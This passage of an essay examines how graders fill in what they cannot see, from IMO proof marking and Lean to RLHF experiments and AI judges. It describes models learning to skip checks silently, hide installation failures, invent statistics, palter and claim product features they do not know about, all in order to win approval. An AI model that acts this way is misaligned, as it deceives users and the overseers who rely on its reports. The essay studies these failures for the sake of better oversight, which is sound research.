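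Another result suggests that experts are generous when a proof is almost finished. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a panel of IMO medallists marked 50 anonymous proofs that an automated judge had already scored. The judge had given 24 of the proofs five or six points out of seven, and the medallists gave 18 of these a higher mark and none a lower one. The medallists may have filled in small missing steps, or the judge may have deducted points without good reason. The medallists and the judge agreed on whether the problem had been solved in 48 of the 50 proofs, so most of the higher marks did not change that verdict.

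### Whether a model gets a student's credit

None of these studies shows that examiners give a model the credit they give a student. Testing this would require showing examiners the same incomplete proof, attributed either to a model or to a student, as Miller and colleagues did with a colleague and a student. The marking studies had no student proofs for comparison, and *The Open Proof Corpus* told its judges not to give this kind of credit at all. Its figures show how experts mark when warned against giving such credit, and examiners without those instructions might be more trusting.

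Examiners have good reasons to trust a model less than a student. The mathematician who thought that nobody would write a step without understanding it was relying on experience with students. A student who states the right intermediate result in the right place has usually learned where it comes from. Models are trained on many finished proofs in which authors say "clearly" and move on, so they can produce the sentence without having worked out the step. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model said it could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3. Judges in both 2025 studies also noticed models checking a few small cases and then asserting the general result, as the careless writer of the last-digit proof might have done.

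These observations concern models from 2025, and a stronger model may well be able to derive nearly every step it omits. If an examiner asks for a missing step and the model derives it correctly, that is fair evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the model had the derivation when it wrote the proof. The same is true of a student who explains a missing line to the examiner the next day.

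### A marker that supplies nothing unverified

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a theorem only when it has verified every step from the axioms and earlier results, so it never accepts a missing step on the assumption that the author knew it. If someone entered the last-digit proof as it stands, Lean would stop at the third step. The author could use an automated procedure to find the missing arithmetic, but Lean would still check the result.

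Petrov and colleagues call formal checking overly punitive as a way of grading, because a minor error can make a mostly correct proof fail. Formal checking also exposes gaps that readers tolerate. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a project to translate proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into a form that a computer can check. One of Euclid's theorems concerns two lines that cross inside a circle. He proves it when both lines pass through the centre and when neither does, but omits the case where only one does. The researchers added that case, and marked 17 such gaps in Book III alone. They admit that what counts as a gap is partly subjective, so people still had to decide which omissions were Euclid's and which were just details required by the formal system.

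People also have to check whether the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone enters the last-digit theorem in Lean and mistakenly adds the assumption that $n$ is odd, then $n^2+1$ is even and greater than 5, so it is never prime and no number satisfies the assumptions. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the worthless theorem that the last digit of $n$ is 7, because a statement about no numbers can't have a counterexample.

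A Lean proof therefore still needs a human reader, though there is much less text to read. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a competition in which people reviewed both the written proofs and the code, and a separate Lean expert evaluated the Lean code. A person reading Lean code can make the same kind of repair as any other reader. Someone who already knows what the theorem is supposed to say may overlook the word "odd".

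## What training rewards when graders fill in what they cannot see

When an examiner gives marks for a step that the writer may only have guessed, the mistake affects one proof. If those marks are used to train a model, the mistake spreads to other answers, because training shifts the model towards whatever earned high marks. If graders assume that a model checks its facts, it could learn to get credit for checking without doing it.

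*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically, motivated by assistants that do part of their work where graders can't see it. Someone who gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up may never have seen the web pages behind it, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that rating.

### Scoring a belief

The theory treats a model's work as a history $h$, meaning everything that happened while the model produced its answer, including searches and failed attempts. Each history has a true value $G(h)$, the value the grader would give it after seeing everything. But the grader sees only part of the history, $O(h)$, and has to guess the rest. The belief function $B(h' \mid o)$ gives the probability that the grader assigns to each possible history $h'$ after seeing $o$. The grader then averages the true values of the possible histories,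 weighted by how likely each one seems. The result is the perceived value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B\big(h' \mid O(h)\big)\, G(h').$$

The overestimation error is the amount by which the perceived value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

$$E^+(h) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)\big), \qquad E^-(h) = \max\big(0,\; G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big).$$

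Overestimation is close to what earlier sections called inflation, except that it compares a score with what the model actually did rather than with what the answer contains.

The theory models graders' choices between two answers with the same formula that developers use to fit a reward model, using perceived values as the scores. Given enough choices, the reward model learns the perceived value of each answer, and training favours the behaviour with the highest average perceived value. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, has the same problem.

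### An answer that may not have been checked

Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the model checked the fact in it and 0 if it didn't, and the model checks half the time. When an answer doesn't mention checking, the grader assumes there is a 0.8 probability that the model checked. The grader therefore values that answer at 0.8, whether or not the model checked. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the average score depends on what the model discloses.

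| What the model mentions | Score if it checked | Score if it didn't | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about checking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Whether it checked, every time | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking, but only when it checked | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Full disclosure lowers the model's average score by 0.3, although the user gets equally good answers either way. With the silent model, the grader underestimates checked answers by 0.2 and overestimates unchecked ones by 0.8. Each kind makes up half of the answers, so the underestimates lower the silent model's average score by 0.1 and the overestimates raise it by 0.4, a net gain of 0.3.

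The same thing happens when graders compare answers in pairs. If two unchecked answers differ only in that one says the model didn't check, graders perceive the other as worth 0.8 more. By the formula for pairwise choices, they prefer it about 69% of the time.

The selective model in the last row does best. It behaves like a job applicant who lists the degree he finished and omits the one he abandoned. In one of Lang and colleagues' own examples, training similarly favours a policy (a way of behaving) that reveals good luck and hides bad luck.

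A grader who knew that the selective model mentions every check it makes would infer from silence that it hadn't checked. The grader would then give silent answers 0, and the average would fall back to 0.5. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the average perceived value equals the average true value if the grader knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly. Graders misjudge answers when they keep a belief about silence that the model's behaviour doesn't justify.

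### When checking costs something

So far the grader's generosity has affected only what the model writes, but if checking is costly, it can also change what the model does. Suppose each check costs 0.3, perhaps in search fees, and the developer subtracts this from both the true value and the training score.

| What the model does | True value | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and says so | 0.7 | 0.7 |
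| Checks and doesn't mention it | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't check and doesn't mention it | 0 | 0.8 |
| Doesn't check and admits it | 0 | 0 |

Training favours the third row, which is worthless to the user. If the grader assumes a check with probability $b$ and a check costs $c$, skipping it silently pays whenever

$$b > 1 - c.$$

With $b = 0.8$, the model learns to skip any check that takes more than 0.2 units of effort, even though a check is worth making whenever it takes less than 1. If checks take less than 0.2, training favours making them and reporting them. A generous grader therefore does little harm where checking takes little effort and the model can report it.

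Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a better reference policy, if graders overestimate its value more on average and also perceive that value as higher. Here the reference policy is the model that checks and says so. The definition requires only that graders end up with false beliefs that raise the score, not that the model intends to deceive them.

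A more suspicious grader would weaken this incentive but create a different one. Suppose checks take no effort and the model always makes them, but reading about a check wastes some of the user's time and lowers the answer's value from 1 to 0.9. The best answer doesn't mention the check. But a grader with $b = 0.8$ gives that answer 0.8 and the longer one 0.9, so training favours the longer one. If the grader were more suspicious, with $b = 0.3$, the model could waste up to 0.7 of the answer's value on proving that it had checked and still score higher.

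Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for cases where a policy's true value is lower than the reference policy's, but graders underestimate it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to discuss what to do next.

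They prove that if training on partial observations produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't also look best to graders, then at least one of these failures must occur. For any policy, the average perceived value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have either more overestimation than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

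Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress the error message when an installation fails. The grader sees only the log, and can't tell a hidden failure from an installation that the assistant never attempted. A failed installation costs 5 points, and hiding one costs a further $r$. When attempting the installation openly is the best policy, training nevertheless favours hiding failures if the grader's suspicion, on seeing a silent log, is below

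$$\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If hiding a failure does as much harm as the failure itself, so that $r = 5$, concealment benefits the assistant unless the grader thinks a hidden failure is at least 50% likely. In simulations with an artificial grader, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the predicted threshold.

### What the theory takes for granted

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The model sees the whole history, and the grader sees a fixed part of it.
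- What the grader sees depends on what happened, and the model can't simply make claims about it.
- The grader's belief depends only on what the grader sees, and stays the same as the model changes.
- Graders tend to choose the answer with the higher perceived value, with a predictable amount of random error.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons, and training finds the policy with the highest perceived value.

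Lang and colleagues consider the assumption about graders' choices optimistic because they expect real graders to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise under it. They also accept that nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a complicated task.

The assumption that the model can't make claims fits a software log better than a written answer. In the example above, "I checked this" earns full marks because the theory treats it as true. A model that could write it falsely would score 1 every time without the grader having to fill in anything. Lang and colleagues deliberately left this problem out.

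The theory also doesn't explain where the grader's belief comes from. A grader might assume the model made a check because a cooperative speaker would have made one, because the model has a good reputation, or because the last twenty answers were right. The consequences for training are the same in each case. A developer can therefore use the theory to predict what happens if graders interpret silence generously, but needs experiments to find out whether they do.

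### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the broader prediction that training on human judgments can raise approval without making answers more correct. They had people judge the work of language models before and after such training, on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Graders could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers hired 35 graders through the freelance site Upwork, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They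 could run the program on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

Graders judged each model version's answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version wrote them. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

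| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported that correctness went from about 52% to about 50% with the general reward. Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false positives doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

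If correctness stayed the same, most or all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Approving one more wrong answer adds one approval and one wrong verdict, while approving one more right answer adds an approval and removes a wrong verdict. The increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and wrong verdicts. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 in every 100 programs, which is nearly the whole rise in approval. In the reading task with the general reward, it is about 8 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the task-specific reward, graders approved about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and about 5 fewer right ones.

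After the AI model was trained with the task-specific reward, graders were wrong 58.5% of the time about questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The graders were as careful with the trained model as with the untrained one. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

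Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct and had people judge the answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less. So the rise in false positives depends on what the training rewards, not just on further training.

### Whether the graders were generous or persuaded

Wen and colleagues asked graders to explain their verdicts, and in the reading task the graders mostly cited what the argument said. One grader accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, although the model had made up the statistics. Others also missed errors that were in the text, calling arguments for wrong answers relevant and logical or judging the evidence sufficient.

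Graders were also less charitable than one might expect. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. At least one grader objected that the argument supported both answers, rather than assuming that the writer had muddled the ending and keeping the part that made sense. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, so graders had less to repair and fewer reasons to reject them.

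Graders may still have filled in something they couldn't see. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. A grader who reads that the passage supports an answer, and can't find the relevant lines in three minutes, may assume they exist, reasoning that nobody would argue from a passage without reading it. That would be an inference under Grice's maxim of Quality. But a grader who ran out of time would give the same verdict, and nobody asked the graders which claims they had found in the passage.

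The programming task is a better match for the theory. In a pilot study, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they saw how the program handled a few easy cases and had to guess the rest. They could do this without assuming that the program's author was being cooperative, just as a shopper can try a torch twice and guess that it will keep working.

Graders may still be assuming that the model writes programs as a human would. A human programmer whose program handles the easy cases has usually understood the problem, so passing easy tests is good evidence that the program will pass harder ones. The graders' method was reasonable on that basis, but it became less reliable when training rewarded the model only for passing two easy tests, which is very similar to what the graders checked. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the graders wrote, whereas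 earlier ones typically failed the first.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite the experiment as a case of evaluators who wrongly believed that a model had done well. The description is fair because the theory covers false beliefs of any origin. But it doesn't make the experiment evidence of conversational inference, since evaluators can form such beliefs in other ways.

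### Time, pay and missing passages

Three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage, but the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why graders did worse afterwards. The effect may still have depended on the limit, since graders with an hour might have caught the errors both before and after training. Wen and colleagues had no group without a time limit. They defend the limit as realistic because developers often rely on anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a judgment.

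Pay is a weaker objection because neither task's scheme favoured a verdict of "correct" over "wrong". Graders in the reading task earned $3 for an accurate verdict and $1.50 for a mistaken one. In the programming task, a grader who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if mistaken, while one who said "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

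Wen and colleagues started from two old, small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about seven billion parameters. A current model would answer many more of these questions correctly, so graders would have fewer wrong answers to accept. But we can't tell from these results how often graders would accept the wrong answers that remained.

The most serious objection, from Chandna and colleagues, is about the training itself. They found in the code for the reading task that the reward model was never given the passage. It scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so it could reward plausibility but not correctness. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

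A model can hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, their model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. This time correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

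That comparison changed several things at once. When the reanalysis kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again, correctness stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing passages therefore explain why the model didn't improve, but the decline in the original setup may have had another cause. The reanalysis covers only one of the three settings and used no human graders, so it doesn't show how people would have judged the repaired model. In the programming task, the training also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

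According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that these limits were deliberate, because human graders with little time can't check a long text either. That makes the experiment more relevant to Lang and colleagues' theory than to ordinary training. A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a grader who can't see what matters, and restoring the passage made reward track correctness again, as the theory predicts. However, the theory assumes that the model has information the grader lacks. In the reading task neither had enough information, and a model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

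Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question how much of it occurs in a standard training process with paid graders. The experiment can't measure that, but it does show that real people accepted many more wrong answers after a model was trained to satisfy a judge that couldn't check its answers.

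### Shoppers who found out later

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the gap between perceived and true value more directly, by having people rate advice before and after they learned how it turned out. They had 200 people shop in a simulated store where the product details were hidden. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the products. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

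Half of the participants used a model trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The researchers scored each participant's true benefit as −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Model trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | True benefit | Regret rate |
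|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The models' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had collected only those would have thought the models equally good. But one model left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, and the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first ratings of that model and how much they benefited.

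This is good evidence that judgments made on the spot can far exceed the true value, because it comes from real people and a known outcome. It is weaker evidence about what causes the gap in practice, because a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the ratings used in training. Also, in the paper's example of a bad answer, the chatbot tells the customer that two products have 8K resolution when neither does. Shoppers who couldn't see the specifications believed this claim without needing to infer anything from what the answer left out.

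To examine how the training affected the chatbot's claims, the same group created versions of the shopping task in which the chatbot had no information about the feature the customer wanted (*Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). An AI judge then sorted the chatbot's statements about the feature into three categories.

| What the chatbot conveyed about the unknown feature | Before training | After training |
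|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product doesn't have it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

In the worked example, the model lost marks for admitting that it had not checked, so training removed the admission. Training had a similar effect on expressions of uncertainty here, but false claims replaced them rather than silence. The chatbot could do better by filling the gap itself than by leaving it for the customer to fill. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These estimated beliefs had changed less than its claims, which suggests that training had mainly altered what the model would assert.

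The paper's result on paltering is closer to implicature. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as when a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. The customer assumes the adviser would have mentioned a serious risk, and so wrongly concludes that there isn't one. Liang and colleagues report that training on immediate ratings made paltering more frequent and more harmful, as the theory predicts when graders interpret omissions generously. But an AI judge identified the paltering, and people who were asked to label such texts for kinds of misleading language agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The ratings were also simulated, so no human grader's inference produced the change.

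### Correcting for what graders assumed

A developer who knew what graders had assumed could correct for it. Suppose that in the worked example the developer knows that graders treat silence as an 80% chance of a check, and has a log of which answers the model checked. When the model discloses whether it checked, the developer can see that graders give checked answers a 1 and unchecked ones a 0. The 0.8 for a silent answer is therefore a weighted average of the two, and the developer can change it to 0 when the log shows that the model didn't check.

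This works only if graders have seen some answers that disclose whether the model checked. If every answer is silent, the developer has a single equation for two unknown values:

$$0.8\, v_{\text{checked}} + 0.2\, v_{\text{unchecked}} = 0.8.$$

Values of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 0.8 and 0.8, which would mean graders don't care about checking, and 0.75 and 1, which would mean they prefer unchecked answers. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty "ambiguity" and show it can be large enough to make a corrected reward unsafe. Correcting for the grader's beliefs found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed to, although the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck.

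Lang and Forré try to make the correction more practical. In an early experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave the hand good marks because they thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could treat the marks as a reward for grasping, which the evaluators thought they had seen, instead of for hovering. Lang and Forré suggest describing a grader's belief by a few features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the model checked the fact", since people don't think in terms of complete histories. They propose using large AI models to approximate those features, but they haven't tested this in practice.

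Any such correction depends on knowing what graders believed. Wen and colleagues nearly found this out by asking graders to explain their verdicts. If they had also asked what graders thought the model had read or checked before answering, they could have used real graders' answers to estimate the probability set at 0.8 in the worked example.

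## Graders given critiques, checklists or AI judges

Developers who don't know what graders assumed about an answer can point out a flaw and see whether the mark changes. Suppose a grader gives "There is a train at 14:05" four out of five, then reads the comment "The answer doesn't say when the train arrives" and lowers the mark to two. The drop doesn't show whether she had overlooked the missing arrival time, noticed and forgiven it, or assumed that the train would arrive that night.

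### Telling a missed flaw from a forgiven one

If graders were asked, after the first mark but before the comment, what information the answer gave the user and what it left out, their replies would distinguish these cases.

| The grader writes | Why the first mark was high |
|---|---|
| "It found a train that gets in tonight" | She supplied the arrival |
| "It gives no arrival time, but the user can look that up" | She noticed the gap and forgave it |
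| "It gave a train at 14:05" | She probably missed the gap |

The third reply is the hardest to interpret, since a grader can notice a gap without mentioning it. The researcher would also need two comparison groups. One would mark the answer twice without reading any comment, because people sometimes change their marks anyway. The other would read a false comment, such as "The answer doesn't say when the train leaves." If the false comment also lowered the mark, graders would be accepting comments without checking them.

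### Critiques written by a model

OpenAI ran two early experiments with critiques, but neither asked graders for such a summary. The first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), gave people a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked for as many criticisms of the summary as they could think of. In half of the cases, they also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt or ignore. The same model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw.

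| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries that their authors judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The model's help therefore lowered ratings of its own summaries by 0.7 points. Most of the extra criticisms concerned minor flaws, and the largest increase was in complaints that a summary had left something out. In one of the paper's examples, a summary describes a story about a humble king as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The passage ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve". A reader might not have raised this criticism because they got the joke and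 took the video game for granted, or because they stopped early and couldn't have known that anything was missing. The second explanation is quite plausible here, because the researchers told people to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but the figures in the table imply that their number rose from about 0.23 per misleading summary without help to 0.39 with it. Some of the fall in ratings could therefore come from invalid criticisms. The people without help were also looking for faults, which tends to make graders stricter, so ordinary graders might have missed or forgiven more faults.

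For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per program. CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs, none of which involves reading the code charitably.

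The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first grader had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another grader reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that grader agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When graders re-reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time.

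The second group shows how often graders disagree anyway, so the comparison is better evidence than a fall in marks alone. But the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% apparently comes from "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT tended to flag worse answers, some of the difference would have appeared even if nobody had read its critiques.

CriticGPT's critiques contained invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. People who edited its critiques produced fewer of both than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it. In another test, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem worked, without running either. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not help them significantly. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak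 evidence about what current AI critics can do.

### Evidence helps more safely than verdicts

Newer experiments suggest that graders' accuracy depends on what the assistant shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. People without help judged 69.3% of these correctly. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, judged 73.3% correctly.

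| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when it was right and did harm when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned people that it could be wrong. As with other confident AI answers, people may have assumed that the verdict had good grounds, or may simply not have checked it. Once people had practised the task, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and a display that included verdicts and confidence lowered it.

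In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong (the latter was not statistically significant). If a grader's AI assistant makes the same mistake as the answer, it won't point the mistake out, and the mark will still reflect whatever the grader missed or filled in.

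### Physicians' checklists

A rubric is written before anyone has seen the answer and lists what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to test language models on 5,000 health conversations. For these conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria (*Medmarks*, 2026), with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth a number of points (ashyadav, *OpenAI Healthbench*, 2025), and GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer meets it. Points earned on one criterion can offset points lost on another.

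Physicians also applied 34 of the more general criteria to models' answers themselves, marking each criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree in

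$$0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$$

of cases, so unanimity in 77.5% is only a moderate improvement on chance. HealthBench's own figures put agreement at 55% to 75%, presumably because they measure it differently, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Differences in physicians' overall leniency explain very little of their disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

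Physicians who filled the gaps differently would produce that pattern. But nobody asked them what they assumed, and missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Graders can still make inferences when a criterion is specific. Suppose a patient with kidney disease mentions that she takes ibuprofen for headaches, and the rubric gives five points out of ten to an answer that "states that the patient should stop the drug".

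| The model's answer | What the grader has to add |
|---|---|
| "Stop taking ibuprofen." | Nothing |
| "Switch from ibuprofen to paracetamol." | Switching means stopping |
| "People with kidney disease shouldn't take ibuprofen." | This applies to the patient |
| "Ibuprofen can make kidney disease worse. Ask your doctor about alternatives." | She should stop before she sees the doctor |

A strict grader might accept only the first answer, while a generous one might accept all four. Almost any patient would understand "People with kidney disease shouldn't take ibuprofen" as advice to stop. The last answer is less clear, because the model could add "but keep taking it until your appointment" without contradicting itself. For a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, that might be the right advice. If the answer meets every other criterion, whether it scores five or ten depends on how the grader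 interprets it.

A real marking scheme left a similar issue unresolved in the Thai bar examination. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three examiners and 26 AI judges the same answers, marking rules and model solutions. One question depended on a company-law exception protecting people who act in good faith. Three answers reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, and the marking rules didn't cover that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of ten, while the third gave them 1 or 2. The generous examiners may have assumed the writers knew the exception, or may just have cared more about the conclusion.

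Twenty-two of the AI judges gave these three answers an average of between 5 and 8, and none consistently marked like the strict examiner. People and AI judges agreed closely on the questions with clear rules. Three answers are too few to establish how either group treats omissions in general, but they show that AI judges can all fail to reproduce a reading that a qualified examiner finds right.

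### Whether AI judges supply missing meaning

AI judges are usually tested on how well they agree with people, but this shows little about how they handle gaps in answers. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 collections of human judgments and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o did best on graded scales, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 with people. All the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. But a judge that gave every answer one point more than people did would have a perfect rank correlation, so the measure can't detect leniency. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models may agree because they share a bias. For example, they would agree if both assumed that the 14:05 goes to Boston.

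In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what mathematics teachers and their interviewers meant in interview transcripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The AI judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, on the grounds that it added information "not explicitly stated".

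The same judge that was too literal about a sensible inference was too generous about a poor one, giving full marks for faithfulness to an interpretation that people rated 2.22. Han and colleagues think the judge rewarded sentences that stayed close to the original's topic, even when they explained little. But the study tested whether the judge would accept inferences that another model had written out, not whether it would fill a gap itself. The examples also come from the cases where people and the judge disagreed most.

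AI judges might also accept what an answer takes for granted. If a model answers "How old is the current king of France?" with an age, the reply presupposes that there is a king. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, gave three models German prompts with false presuppositions of this kind, along with other models' responses. The three models had to classify each response as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or unclear.

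| Judge | Matched human labels, first set of prompts | Matched human labels, second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 63% |
| Llama 8B | 44% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 38% |

Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so the two small models did little better than chance. Sieker and Zarrieß had identified the false presupposition for the judges, so these errors don't show that the judges accepted it as true. In ordinary use, a judge would first have to detect the presupposition, which makes the task harder.

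The word "hypocritical" in the title refers to a wider comparison of 14 models, many of which judged language better than they produced it. GPT-4o rejected only 38% of the false presuppositions in the second set when it produced its own answers. GPT-5 showed the reverse in a task that required choosing between phrases like "a sun" and "the sun". It always chose correctly but judged only 86% of finished sentences correctly. Sieker and Zarrieß didn't test implicature or conversational repair, and they caution that their results may not extend to either. Whether AI judges fill gaps as people do is therefore still largely untested.

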